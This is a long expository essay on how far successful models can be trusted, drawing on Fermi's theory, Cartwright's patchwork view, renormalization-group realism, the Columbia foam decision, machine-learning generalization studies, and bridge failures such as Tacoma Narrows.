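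The estimate also depends on a calculation that keeps only the simplest term. The neglected terms grow large near the estimated limit, so the calculation becomes unreliable there. For this reason *Electroweak Gauge Bosons at Future Electron-Positron Colliders* treats the limit as gradual and concludes only that something has to replace Fermi's interaction before collision energies reach 1,000 GeV.

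Another assumption is that the theory includes the right particles and interactions. Fermi's original version had only one type of interaction. As *The Higgs Boson and its Physics* (2023) recounts, this could not account for many observed beta decays, so George Gamow and Edward Teller added another. These failures occurred at energies of around a thousandth of a GeV, hundreds of thousands of times below the calculated limit. An undiscovered light particle that interacted very weakly could also cause small discrepancies at any energy, as could an effect that depended on something other than energy, such as the density of the surrounding matter. The calculation gives an energy by which Fermi's theory must have failed, but below that energy it limits only the errors from the kinds of omission that physicists thought to account for.

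### Formulas with no built-in scale

A formula fitted to data usually gives no indication of where it will fail. For example, when a weight swings from a pivot on a rigid rod, gravity pulls it back toward the bottom with a force proportional to $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle from the vertical. Suppose an experimenter does not know this and measures the force to within one percent at angles up to 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees. The results will fit $F = k\theta$, where $k$ is a constant, because the true force differs from a straight line by less than 0.2 percent in that range. At 3 radians, with the weight almost directly above the pivot, the fitted formula gives a force of $3k$, but the true force is about $0.14k$.

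The experimenter could not have seen the problem in the data or in $k$. Statistical error bars would not have helped much either, because they are usually calculated on the assumption that the equation has the right form. If the experimenter had measured $k$ to a tenth of a percent, the stated uncertainty of the prediction at 3 radians would also have been a tenth of a percent.

Someone who knows the geometry can calculate where the same straight line stops being accurate. Since $\sin\theta = \theta - \theta^3/6 + \cdots$, the relative error of the approximation is about $\theta^2/6$, which reaches one percent at 14 degrees. Whether people can calculate a model's boundary therefore depends on what they know about the causes behind it as well as on the equation. A constant in a fitted formula combines the effects of everything at work during the tests, and it is hard to tell from the constant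 which of those things will change.

An essay on the website Meaningness makes a similar point with an electronic amplifier. In the simplest model, the output voltage is the input voltage times a constant, plus an offset. This is very accurate for small inputs. Larger inputs push the amplifier toward its maximum output, so the output flattens out and the signal is distorted. Still larger inputs melt its components. Engineers know roughly where each of these happens, because they designed the amplifier to follow the model and bought parts made to specification.

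Most models describe things that people did not build to match them. The essay argues that a model in molecular biology works "usually", under conditions that are partly unknown and too numerous to list, so its domain has no definite edge that anyone could calculate. Even transistors, which are among the best-understood devices, malfunction when a cosmic ray hits them.

### Cartwright's patchwork

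The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks physics owes much of its success to situations that people have arranged to suit its models. In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws* (1994, later a chapter of her book *The Dappled World*), she is willing to grant that the laws of physics are literally true in those situations. She calls the belief that they hold everywhere "fundamentalism", and denies that their truth in arranged situations is a reason to accept it.

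Her best-known example comes from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who wrote in 1933 that a physicist could not predict where a thousand-dollar bill would land after the wind swept it across St. Stephen's Square. Newton's second law states that a body's acceleration equals the force on it divided by its mass. To use the law, a physicist first has to describe the situation in terms from which mechanics can derive the forces. This is easy for a falling coin. For the bill, mechanics gives the force of gravity but has no model of gusts acting on crumpled paper.

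Cartwright asks what justifies the common view that the wind also exerts a force on the bill, one that is only hard to calculate. Success with coins and planets shows that mechanics is true in its domain, but not how far that domain extends. She would read the second law as a *ceteris paribus* law, one that holds provided nothing interferes. In her view, gravity still contributes to the bill's acceleration, but causes that are not forces may contribute too. She does not think the bill refutes mechanics, because a theory that cannot describe a situation is inapplicable there rather than false.

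She anticipates the reply that wind consists of molecules, which must exert ordinary forces on the paper, and answers that this assumes what is in dispute. She would accept it if somebody produced a molecular model that fitted the wind well, had systematic rules for deriving forces from it, and correctly predicted the bill's motion. Airplanes do not persuade her, because engineers build them to fit models that already work.

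Another of Cartwright's examples does less to support her view. Some optical fibers carry pulses of light that keep their shape over very long distances, because one effect that widens the pulse and another that narrows it cancel out. This happens only when the fiber and the laser suit each other. The fibers and lasers available to the researchers who first tried it in 1980 happened to match, so it would have been wrong to infer that all such fibers carry stable pulses. But as Cartwright admits, physicists explain both the success and its limits with a more general theory of light and matter, which is what a fundamentalist would expect. She replies that success needs no such explanation: "Theories are successful where they are successful, and that's that."

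Her own suggestion is that different laws may govern different domains, like a patchwork, with no single system behind them.

### The case for laws that hold everywhere

Carl Hoefer defends the traditional view in *For Fundamentalism*. He thinks Cartwright's limit on generalizing comes close to the rule that laws hold only where we can show that they hold, which would mean not generalizing at all. It also sets a test that nobody could pass. To show that quantum mechanics applies to the burning gasoline in a car engine, a physicist would have to write down and solve its equation for every particle in the cylinder. Hoefer argues that a fundamentalist can admit this is impossible and still believe that the particles obey the equation.

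His positive argument is that matter is much the same everywhere. Physicists can solve the quantum equation for a hydrogen atom exactly, and the resulting energy levels match the light that hydrogen gives off. A hydrogen atom in a laboratory instrument is plausibly the same sort of thing as one in a living room, so the simplest assumption is that whatever governs one governs the other.

Cartwright replied in print that atoms in different places are subject to different influences. She also denies that theories hold only inside laboratories. In her view, a theory holds roughly wherever its concepts can correctly describe everything relevant to the outcome, and she doubts that quantum mechanics can do this for an atom in every setting.

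David Spurrett, another critic, starts from Cartwright's admission that fundamental laws are sometimes true. If causes can be combined in a way that keeps each law true while several act at once, then the laws hold in many messy situations as well as in tidy ones. Cartwright already accepts something like this for gravity acting on the bill. The remaining dispute is whether the wind's push is a force like any other, and here the critics seem to have the better case. Aerodynamics, for example, describes a gliding gull tolerably well, even though nobody designed gulls to fit a model.

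Hoefer concedes that present physics is false in places, and he defends the laws of a future theory that nobody has. He says that if present physics were final, he would have to accept that Cartwright's picture was more accurate.

In practice, neither side would trust a calculation of where the bill will land, but they disagree about how far further work could improve it. On Hoefer's view, better data on the wind and the paper should keep improving the prediction as far as anyone can carry out the calculation. Cartwright's view is that the improvement may stop because some of the causes do not fit into the theory.

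### Believing the parts that work

Philosophers disagree about what to believe about a theory that works inside known limits. Scientific realists hold that a theory's success is a reason to think it is at least roughly right about things nobody can observe directly. Their critics point to the many successful theories that turned out to be false. Most realists now answer that one should believe only the parts of a theory that produced its successes. The philosopher Kyle Stanford objected in 2006 that those parts are easy to pick out in hindsight, and that realists should be able to name them in advance.

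Porter Williams and James Fraser think that effective theories make this possible in quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics. In *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, Williams (2017) argues that we should ask what our world is approximately like, given that the theory is approximately true. Philosophers usually ask what the world would be like if the theory were true in every respect, down to the smallest distances, but physicists do not believe that of any quantum field theory they use. Nobody has constructed a mathematically exact version of a realistic one either, so philosophers who insist on exactness end up studying simplified worlds with two or three spacetime dimensions instead of four.

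Fraser (2018), in *Renormalization and the Formulation of Scientific Realism*, describes a method for separating the trustworthy parts from the rest. It uses a set of techniques called the *renormalization group*:

1. Physicists choose a maximum energy, the *cutoff*, and ignore anything above it.
2. They lower the cutoff a little. The effects of what they have removed go into adjusted values for the strengths of the remaining interactions, so that predictions at low energies stay the same.
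3. They repeat this many times and watch how the strengths change.

Theories that differ greatly at high energies look nearly the same at low ones. In Fraser's example, which has a single field and infinitely many possible interactions, only two numbers matter at low energies, a mass and one interaction strength. Fraser concludes that the success of today's particle physics supports what it implies about larger distances, such as how the values of a field at well-separated points are related, but not what it implies about the smallest ones. The larger-scale features hardly depend on the unknown physics at high energies, so he expects them to survive in future theories. He draws a comparison with the equations of fluid flow, which treat water as continuous and get its bulk behavior right.

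This would improve on Newton's position, since Newton could not tell which parts of his theory of gravity would last. But Fraser acknowledges that the features he wants to be a realist about are so close to the measured results that believing in them may amount to little more than believing the predictions.

### Ruetsche's doubts

Laura Ruetsche raises a more serious objection, that the renormalization group compares only theories within a certain space of possibilities, in practice other quantum field theories, and the true theory may lie outside it. In *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018) she argues that the strategy only makes the old doubts about successful theories "retreat a level". Fraser grants that the point has force for theories of quantum gravity, where it is much less clear that the method applies. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) also finds this kind of realism problematic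 when applied to an effective theory of spacetime.

In *A Problem of Scale* (2025), Ruetsche questions the mathematics that makes the unwanted interactions fade. Each interaction has a number $d$, its *mass dimension*, which determines the units of its strength $g$. To compare strengths that have different units, physicists multiply each by a power of the cutoff $\Lambda$:

$$\tilde g = \Lambda^{d-4}\, g$$

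If $d$ is 6 and the cutoff falls to a tenth of its starting value, $\tilde g$ falls to a hundredth of its starting value, even if $g$ has not changed. Ruetsche points out that multiplying by a fixed energy would cancel the units just as well, and then this decrease would disappear. She suspects that a choice made for convenience is being treated as an explanation.

The worry seems answerable, at least for Fermi's theory. Its interaction has $d = 6$, and neutrinos interact less at low energies whatever units physicists use. The moving cutoff roughly represents the energy of the experiment.

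Ruetsche uses Fermi's theory against the argument in another way, however. The renormalization group leads physicists to expect that low-energy theories will contain only interactions with a $d$ of 4 or less, but Fermi's theory is a low-energy theory that breaks this rule. One can answer that such interactions are expected to become weak at low energies, and this one has. A free neutron lasts about a quarter of an hour before it decays, which is extremely long in particle physics. But no interaction with a smaller $d$ turns neutrons into protons at low energies, so the theory of beta decay consists entirely of a term that is negligible for most purposes. Showing that a neglected effect is small does not show that it is unimportant for every use.

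Her objection about the space of possible theories is harder to answer, and it matters more outside physics. Fraser's argument requires a catalog of alternative theories and a rule for how each behaves at larger scales. Particle physicists have a good, though perhaps incomplete, version of both. Ecologists and economists have nothing comparable for most of their models, and engineers who work with fitted formulas often have only their test records.

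## What a record of successful predictions proves

People who cannot say why a model works may still have its *track record*, its history of correct and incorrect predictions. The usual argument from a track record has three lines:

1. The model has predicted well many times.
2. The next case is like the earlier ones in the respects that matter.
3. So the model will predict well in the next case.

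Most people trust a tide table only for this reason. Good evidence for both premises makes the conclusion reasonable to rely on, though not certain, because a model can be wrong by chance even when both premises are true. A long list of successes supports only the first premise. Much of the disagreement about track records is over what could support the second, that the next case is like the others.

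### What 112 safe flights could show

On October 31, 2002, eleven weeks before Columbia's last launch, NASA managers met to decide whether the next shuttle was ready to fly. Earlier that month, a 4 by 5 by 12 inch piece of foam had broken off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation where struts join the fuel tank to the front of the shuttle, and had gouged the insulation on a booster rocket. The manager of the tank project presented reasons to fly anyway, including that in 112 flights foam had never done damage that endangered a shuttle. The managers accepted the rationale.

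The slide had no equation on it, but the managers were relying on a simple model in which foam strikes cost money to repair and do not threaten the crew. To see how much its perfect record was worth, suppose that every flight has the same chance $p$ of a disaster caused by foam, whatever happened on the others. The chance of 112 flights without one is then $(1-p)^{112}$. To find an upper limit on $p$, statisticians usually look for the value that would make so clean a record only 5 percent likely:

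$$(1-p)^{112} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/112} \approx 0.026$$

With 95 percent confidence, 112 safe flights rule out only disaster rates above about 2.6 percent, or one flight in 38. At that rate, NASA would have had a 93 percent chance of losing at least one shuttle in the next hundred flights. Ruling out rates above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 safe flights.

The loss of Columbia two flights later does not show that the risk from foam had changed. If foam had always had a one percent chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, NASA would still have had about one chance in three of completing 112 flights without losing a shuttle to foam.

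The result also depends on which flights one counts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the left ramp had shed foam on six flights before Columbia's last one. NASA had overlooked two of them, and the slide counted only three.

| Flights counted | Disasters from foam | Disaster rates ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 112, all those on the slide | 0 | above 2.6% |
| 6, with known loss of ramp foam | 0 | above 39% |
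| 3, the ramp losses on the slide | 0 | above 63% |

All three calculations are correct, but they apply to different situations. The 2.6 percent limit applies to a flight that nobody knows anything about yet. Once cameras had shown a large piece of foam hitting Columbia, the most similar flights were the few on which the ramp had broken apart, and they gave almost no reassurance.

NASA's safety office had also told the October meeting that there was a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area. Its analysts counted 61 flights, leaving out three known losses from earlier years, and treated the right-hand ramp as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen it do so. The board counted seven losses from the left ramp on the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent.

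Counting safe landings also treats near misses as ordinary successes. In December 1988, debris from the nose cap of a booster hit Atlantis, leaving 707 marks and knocking off a tile. The tile happened to lie over a thick aluminum plate that covered an antenna. The mission's commander, Robert Gibson, later told the board that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through. The debris was not foam, but the damage was a warning of what a strike could do.

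### New facts and fitted facts

A plain count also gives every success the same weight, and philosophers have argued since the 1840s about whether it should. In their terms, a theory *accommodates* a fact that it was built to fit, and *predicts* a fact that it yields without having been built to fit it, even if the fact was already known. William Whewell thought that prediction supports a theory more strongly than accommodation does. John Stuart Mill replied that the difference is only psychological, since the theory and the fact are the same in either case.

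One argument for Whewell's side is that a flexible enough model can fit any data. A curve with ten adjustable constants can pass through any ten points, so fitting them is no evidence that the curve has the right shape. Checking the curve against an eleventh point would test its shape.

People sometimes adjust their story to suit the evidence. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) works through a murder based on a real California case. A man runs from a park where someone has just stabbed a drug dealer, and he has the victim's blood on his clothes. He says he was only a witness and the killer was a huge Samoan. About one person in a hundred in that city is a Pacific Islander. Tests also find DNA at the scene that belongs to neither the suspect nor the victim and is of a type far more common among Samoans than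 in most other groups.

Whether this helps the defendant depends on whether he had heard about the DNA before he described the killer. Mortera and Thompson give a guilty man a 5 percent chance of naming a Samoan if he had not heard, and a 100 percent chance if he had. If he was an innocent witness, they put the chance that the killer was Samoan at 1 percent. They allow a 50 percent chance that a witness who saw some other killer would go along with the DNA report. A simplified calculation also assumes that a Samoan killer would certainly leave such DNA and that it would turn up by coincidence 1 percent of the time.

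| | If he is the killer | If he is a witness |
|---|---|---|
| He names a Samoan without knowing of the DNA | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| He names a Samoan after hearing of the DNA | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.015 |

The DNA and his story together favor innocence by 20 to 1 if he spoke without knowing the DNA result, but by only about 1.5 to 1 if he knew it. The date of the DNA report does not matter in itself, so a report that sat in a locked drawer for a month before he spoke would help him just as much as one written afterward.

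This suggests that the order of events matters as a clue to how people arrived at a theory, which is a weaker claim than Whewell's. Mortera and Thompson also cite Syrjänen, who argues that accommodated facts can be as good as predicted ones or better, because careless researchers can mishandle data collected after the theory as easily as data collected before it.

According to the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, a claim has passed a *severe test* if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have shown worse agreement had the claim been false. Fitting ten constants to ten points is not a severe test, because the curve would have fitted even if it were wrong. But if someone measures everybody in a room and reports the average height, that claim has passed a severe test even though it was built entirely from the data, because careful measuring would be very unlikely to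 give that average if it were wrong.

How severely a record tests a claim depends on the claim as well as on the data. If foam destroyed one shuttle in ten, the chance of 112 safe flights would be less than one in 100,000, so those flights severely tested the claim that the rate was below 10 percent, but they were a poor test of the claim that it was below 1 percent. Similarly, Crater's success with small pieces of foam did not severely test its use on Columbia, because those shots could not have revealed an error that appears only with large pieces.

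### Which cases are alike

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume gave the classic reason to doubt that anyone can prove the next case will be like the earlier ones. Logic cannot prove it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change. Experience does not seem to prove it either, since the argument that the future will resemble the past because it always has so far assumes what it is meant to prove. Hume concluded that we form such expectations by habit, and he did not think that we could or should stop.

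Nelson Goodman made the problem worse in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Even if the future resembles the past, it can do so in many ways, and we have to choose among them. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and first examined before a certain date, say January 1, 2050, or that is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two imply different colors for emeralds first dug up in 2051.

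Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as an artificial word with a date built into it, because someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date, green after) would need a date to define "green". He proposed preferring words that people have often used successfully in past predictions. This describes what we do, but it relies on the past success of those words to decide which records of success to trust.

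Models run into the same difficulty without any invented words. In the earlier example of a weight swinging on a rod, both $k\theta$ and $k\sin\theta$ fitted every measurement at small angles, and near the top one gave a force about twenty times the other. There is also a general recipe for producing such rivals. If a model $m(x)$ fits the data at the tested points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then so does

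$$m(x) + c\,(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_n)$$

for any number $c$, because the added term is zero at every tested point. By choosing $c$, one can get any prediction at all for a new value of $x$. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, draws the general conclusion that "Data *alone* cannot enforce *any* conclusion". He adds that testing every assumption first would not solve the problem, because nobody can test an assumption under conditions that nobody has thought of.

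In his *material theory of induction*, first published in 2003, the philosopher John Norton argues that particular facts about the subject justify each inference. He thinks Hume and Goodman were looking for the wrong kind of answer, a general rule that would justify every inference from past to future. His best-known example compares two arguments of the same form, so we couldn't use a rule about form to tell them apart. The first is that some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all of them do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all of them do. The first is good because samples of a pure element generally share their physical properties, while the second is bad because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

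On this view, we may project "green" to unexamined emeralds because mineralogists know that an emerald's color comes from traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, and nothing they know suggests that the color depends on when someone digs up the stone.

Critics object that each of these facts needs support from some further inference, which needs facts of its own, and so on without end. In *small-e empiricism*, Norton (2026) argues that the usual versions of Hume's problem cannot be stated if there is no universal rule of induction to justify, though he accepts that even strong inductive support can fail. He has compared the sciences to an arch whose stones hold each other up. But an arch also rests on foundations, so a skeptic can ask what the sciences rest on. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, Norton's account still has a practical advantage over Hume's, because it replaces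 a worry about the whole of nature with a question about a particular material, such as foam or wax, that people can investigate.

NASA's slide did include claims of the kind Norton asks for. According to the slide, the design of the ramp had not changed since the 51st tank, and there had been no changes of design, process or equipment over the last 60 tanks. Both claims were false, because the design had changed with the 76th tank, though that change may not have affected the danger. The slide also included assurances that the workers who applied the foam were experienced, that inspection had not changed, and that the ramp was exactly as likely to lose foam as on earlier flights. The managers needed to know where loose foam could travel and what it would do to each part of the wing, and they did not.

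### The scheme that had always paid

A perfect record is most misleading when it comes from a fraud. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in the form of a dialogue. A spokesperson for "Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated" points out that everyone who has withdrawn their money after two years has received 144 percent of what they put in. The spokesperson says that expecting the same for the next investors is empirical, and that any other expectation is mere theory.

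A character called the Epistemologist answers that nobody has observed the next investors' returns or the link between past and future returns. Predicting future returns from past ones requires a theory, and at least two are available. The firm's owner may be honestly earning 20 percent a year, which comes to 44 percent over two years. Or he may be running a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money and collapses when new money runs out.

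While the scheme lasts, the payments are about equally likely whether the owner is honest or a fraud, so observing them hardly changes the odds between the two. If other knowledge makes fraud a hundred times as likely as an honest return of 20 percent every year, fraud remains about a hundred times as likely after any number of payments. A swindler makes the payments too, to attract more money, so they are not a severe test of the owner's honesty.

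A Scientist in the dialogue suggests, as a compromise, projecting the record only within the context where people observed it. The Epistemologist replies that choosing a context already requires a theory. When 2025 began, physicists had measured the electron's mass only in earlier years, but they rightly did not treat the new year as a new context. Continuing the pattern is right for electrons, which have no known parts that could change. Yudkowsky sets two conditions for relying on past cases without further thought: there should be only one defensible set of comparison cases, and the new case should be as similar to those cases as they are to each other.

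Some readers thought that this made an easy judgment look hard. They argued that the right comparison class is usually obvious, and that anyone with common sense would compare the firm with other offers of high, steady returns, most of which turn out to be scams. An investor could then predict fraud from past cases without any theory of the owner's motives. Others answered that Yudkowsky was talking about this very choice, to compare the firm with similar offers instead of with its own past payments.

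The first group is right that people often choose a good comparison class without philosophy. They can do so because they know something about fraud, and that knowledge fills the role Yudkowsky gives to a theory. Without such knowledge, the right class may not be obvious. Experienced engineers and managers compared Columbia's flight with 112 others when the six with ramp damage were the better comparison, and there is a good case that none of the six was close enough either. Yudkowsky was criticizing reassurance drawn from the good behavior of AI systems so far, though some readers doubted that anyone argued quite so crudely.

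### Whether success means that a model has found the law

If a model has captured the law behind its data, its users are in a much better position to judge which cases are alike. Newton's law of gravitation,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

makes the force between a planet and its star depend on their two masses and the distance between them. Anyone who accepts the law knows that a heavier star matters and that the planet's color does not. Scientific realists often rely on Hilary Putnam's argument, from 1975, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true.

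In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, so the law behind the data was known in advance. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match.

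Next they trained the network a little further, this time to predict forces. They gave it the correct force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to match the network's answers. For one sample of systems the program found

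$$F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

and for another $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. Five samples gave five different formulas, and none of them was Newton's. When Vafa and colleagues applied the same search to a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

Early in the 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and his rules predicted their positions very well without Newton's later concept of gravity. Newton's law, Kepler's ellipses and a patchwork of rules of thumb would all predict positions accurately, so accurate predictions are weak evidence for any one of them. Vafa and colleagues think their network relied on such a patchwork.

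However, their test shows only how the network performed after further training on a new task, and the network might have contained information about forces that this training did not bring out. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the network and found a simpler fault. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from its training which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it could hardly have worked out the accurate distances that Newton's law requires.

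Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on the coordinates themselves and varied how many past positions each network could use. They measured how well a simple linear formula could recover the force, or the shape of the ellipse, from a network's internal values:

| Past positions available | Force ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

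There is a reason why two positions can be enough. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) + \vec a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec r$ is the planet's position and $\vec a$ its acceleration, which depends on the present distance from the star. That works if the star's mass is the same in every example, as it was for Liu and colleagues. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues the mass varied, and a network that saw only two positions could not have worked out how heavy the star was. The success with two positions therefore may not carry over to the original problem. It is also possible for a network to contain a value from which someone can read off the force without using that value to make its predictions.

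The networks with longer histories predicted better because averaging over many positions made them less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose the network with the best record would have picked the one that encoded ellipses more clearly than forces. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based networks would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they report no experiment that tests this.

### Whether machine-learning models predict at all

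In machine learning, any output of a trained model is called a "prediction", even one about a photograph from the training data. Philosophers use the word more strictly. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue that most of the successful outputs are closer to accommodations than to predictions in the sense that Whewell and Mill debated.

One network was trained to find breast cancer in small images of lymph-node tissue from a single Dutch hospital. On slides from the same hospital that it had never seen, it scored 0.98, where 1 means perfect separation of cancerous from healthy tissue and 0.5 is chance. Pizzochero and Ratti count its correct answers as accommodations rather than predictions, although engineers would call this an out-of-sample test. They argue that training selects a model for the patterns in its data, and that new slides from the same hospital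 have the same patterns, including the way the staff stain the tissue.

The network scored 0.94 on slides from a second hospital, which prepared and stained them differently. Pizzochero and Ratti treat its correct answers there as a mixture of prediction and accommodation. They also consider those answers better evidence than the first hospital's results that the network had learned to recognize signs of cancer. A network that relied on the first hospital's stains would have done just as well on that hospital's slides but badly on the second's.

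They argue that their account does not turn every prediction into an accommodation. Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight drew on what physicists already knew about gravity, but he worked from principles specific to physics, which constrained the theory independently of any data he fitted. Machine-learning models start from very general assumptions, so nearly everything they get right comes from patterns in the training data. This is a problem for Putnam's argument, because if training explains why a model succeeds on familiar patterns, the success is no miracle, and there is less reason to infer that the model has captured the truth.

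Success on new slides from the same hospital seems to be more than "pure accommodation." A network that had merely memorized its training images would have failed on the new slides, so in Mayo's terms this was a severe test of the claim that the network will work on more slides from that hospital, though not of the claim that it recognizes cancer on slides from any hospital. Developers who report a single accuracy figure often leave unclear which claim they are making.

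Pizzochero and Ratti also tried to measure how predictive each output is. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, and they calculated how far a new image's list lies from those of the most similar training images, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used the ten nearest training images, the median distance for images from the second hospital was 0.11 when the network was right and 0.19 when it was wrong. The network's stated confidence also fell as the distance rose. Users could take a large distance as a warning that the record may not apply to that image.

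A small distance is less informative. The median distance for correct answers was almost the same on new slides from the first hospital as on slides from the second, although the slides looked different enough for Pizzochero and Ratti to treat the second hospital as the stronger test. The distance measures how similar the network's representations of two images are. If training has left the network insensitive to a difference that matters for diagnosis, it will place an unfamiliar image among familiar ones and answer confidently.

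## How a working model stops working when conditions change

A model can stop working without any change to its equations when the system it describes moves into a regime where other causes dominate. In natural and engineered systems, this happens in at least five ways: a small effect grows, the system crosses a threshold, a measurement stops tracking what it stood for, a background condition changes, or errors that used to cancel no longer cancel. Economic models can also fail because people react to policies and forecasts. Sometimes the old records contained a warning that people missed, but not always.

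### An effect that used to be small

Modelers leave out things that seem not to matter. In *How Modeling Can Go Wrong*, the philosopher Rescher (2012) considers oversimplification by far the most common way for models to fail, and says that people often learn only in hindsight which omissions were harmful. He argues that we can know our knowledge has gaps but cannot list the missing facts, because anyone who could list them would already know them.

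In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. According to Brady's *the 30 year failure cycle*, they found that several famous bridges had collapsed even though their designers followed the accepted practice of the day. In the early bridges of each type, some factor had little effect on strength or stability. As engineers built longer and lighter bridges of that type, "this factor became of primary importance and led to failure".

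The Dee Bridge in Britain, which fell in 1847, had cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties that engineers believed added strength. Instead, the ties squeezed and bent the beams. This did little harm in short spans, but the Dee Bridge's spans, at almost 100 feet, were the longest of the kind. Henry Petroski, an engineer who writes about failures, recounts in American Scientist (2004) that the government inspector disliked the design but virtually admitted that he passed the bridge because so many similar ones seemed to be standing up well.

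The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in 1940, had a main span of more than half a mile. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, wanted a slender deck and made it 8 feet deep, or 1/350 of the span. The span was 72 times the deck's width, more than twice the ratio for the George Washington Bridge in New York. The Tacoma bridge weighed under 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the New York bridge. Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, which calculates how a suspension bridge's cables and deck share a load as they sag under it. The theory correctly showed that long bridges need less stiffening against traffic than engineers had once thought.

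On November 7, 1940, in a wind of 42 miles per hour, the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge began to twist and then broke up. *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the report of the federal board of inquiry, concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind. But it also found that rules for stiffness against static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones (conclusions reprinted in STRUCTURE, *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*).

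A simplified equation for a twisting deck shows why:

$$I\ddot\theta + (c - aU)\,\dot\theta + k\,\theta = 0$$

$\theta$ is the angle of twist, and each dot means a rate of change over time. $I$ measures how hard it is to set the deck turning, $k$ is its stiffness, $c$ is the friction that drains energy from the motion, $U$ is the wind speed, and $a$ measures how strongly the wind feeds energy into a deck that is already twisting. If $U$ is below $c/a$, a small twist dies away. If $U$ is above $c/a$, each swing is larger than the last. When the deck is still, the first two terms are zero and only $k$ matters, so measuring a deck under parked trucks gives no information about $c/a$. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, this kind of flutter usually begins only at wind speeds of around 100 miles per hour, so leaving it out did no harm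 on most bridges.

Engineers still disagree about exactly how the motion started, but there had been many warnings that wind could move a light deck. Wind had wrecked suspension bridges since 1818, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, added stiffening trusses and diagonal cables for that reason. His methods worked so well that by the 1900s engineers had stopped worrying about wind, and they gradually left the trusses and cables out of new designs as unnecessary. In Sibly and Walker's words, the reasons for the old design methods "were forgotten and so were their limits of validity". In the 1930s several slender bridges moved noticeably in the wind, including the Golden Gate.

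The Tacoma bridge had heaved up and down since its construction. This was a warning, but it could also seem reassuring, because the board found no evidence that the vertical movements had damaged the structure. The twisting on the last morning was a new kind of motion, which probably started when a cable band slipped. Rescher's point about unknown gaps fits this case only partly, because the profession had once had the knowledge and lost it.

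Footbridge designs failed in the same way, though less disastrously. Designers ignored the slight sideways force people exert as they walk. In 1999 engineers tested the Passerelle Solferino in Paris with 150 people dancing to a beat, but on opening day it swayed sideways and the authorities closed it. London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in 2000. Once a bridge moved a little, walkers fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. Crowds had already made large road bridges sway in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987, but footbridge designers treated these as oddities.

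Sibly and Walker also noticed that the collapses they studied came about 30 years apart, perhaps because each generation of engineers forgets what the last one knew. This argument is much weaker than their account of the mechanism. Petroski expected a cable-stayed bridge to fail around 2000, and when none did, he counted the two footbridges instead. The Tay Bridge in Scotland, which fell in 1879, fits the series poorly, because its spans were no longer than others of its time and the head of the inquiry called it badly designed, built and maintained.

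### A threshold hidden in a smooth trend

A system can also change abruptly without any new cause, as a simple equation shows:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r + x - x^3$$

As an illustration, $x$ can represent the state of a lake, from clear (negative) to choked with algae (positive), and $r$ the supply of nutrients, though no real lake follows the equation exactly. The lake settles where $dx/dt = 0$, which means $r = x^3 - x$. If $r$ starts at −1, the only steady state is at $x = -1.32$. As $r$ rises slowly to 0, this steady state moves smoothly to −1.00.

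A straight line fitted to measurements of the lake over this range gives −0.84 at $r = 0.5$. But the lower steady state exists only up to $r = 2/(3\sqrt3) \approx 0.385$, where it has reached −0.58. Beyond that point, the lake moves rapidly to the only remaining steady state, at about 1.15. At $r = 0.5$ the true value is 1.19.

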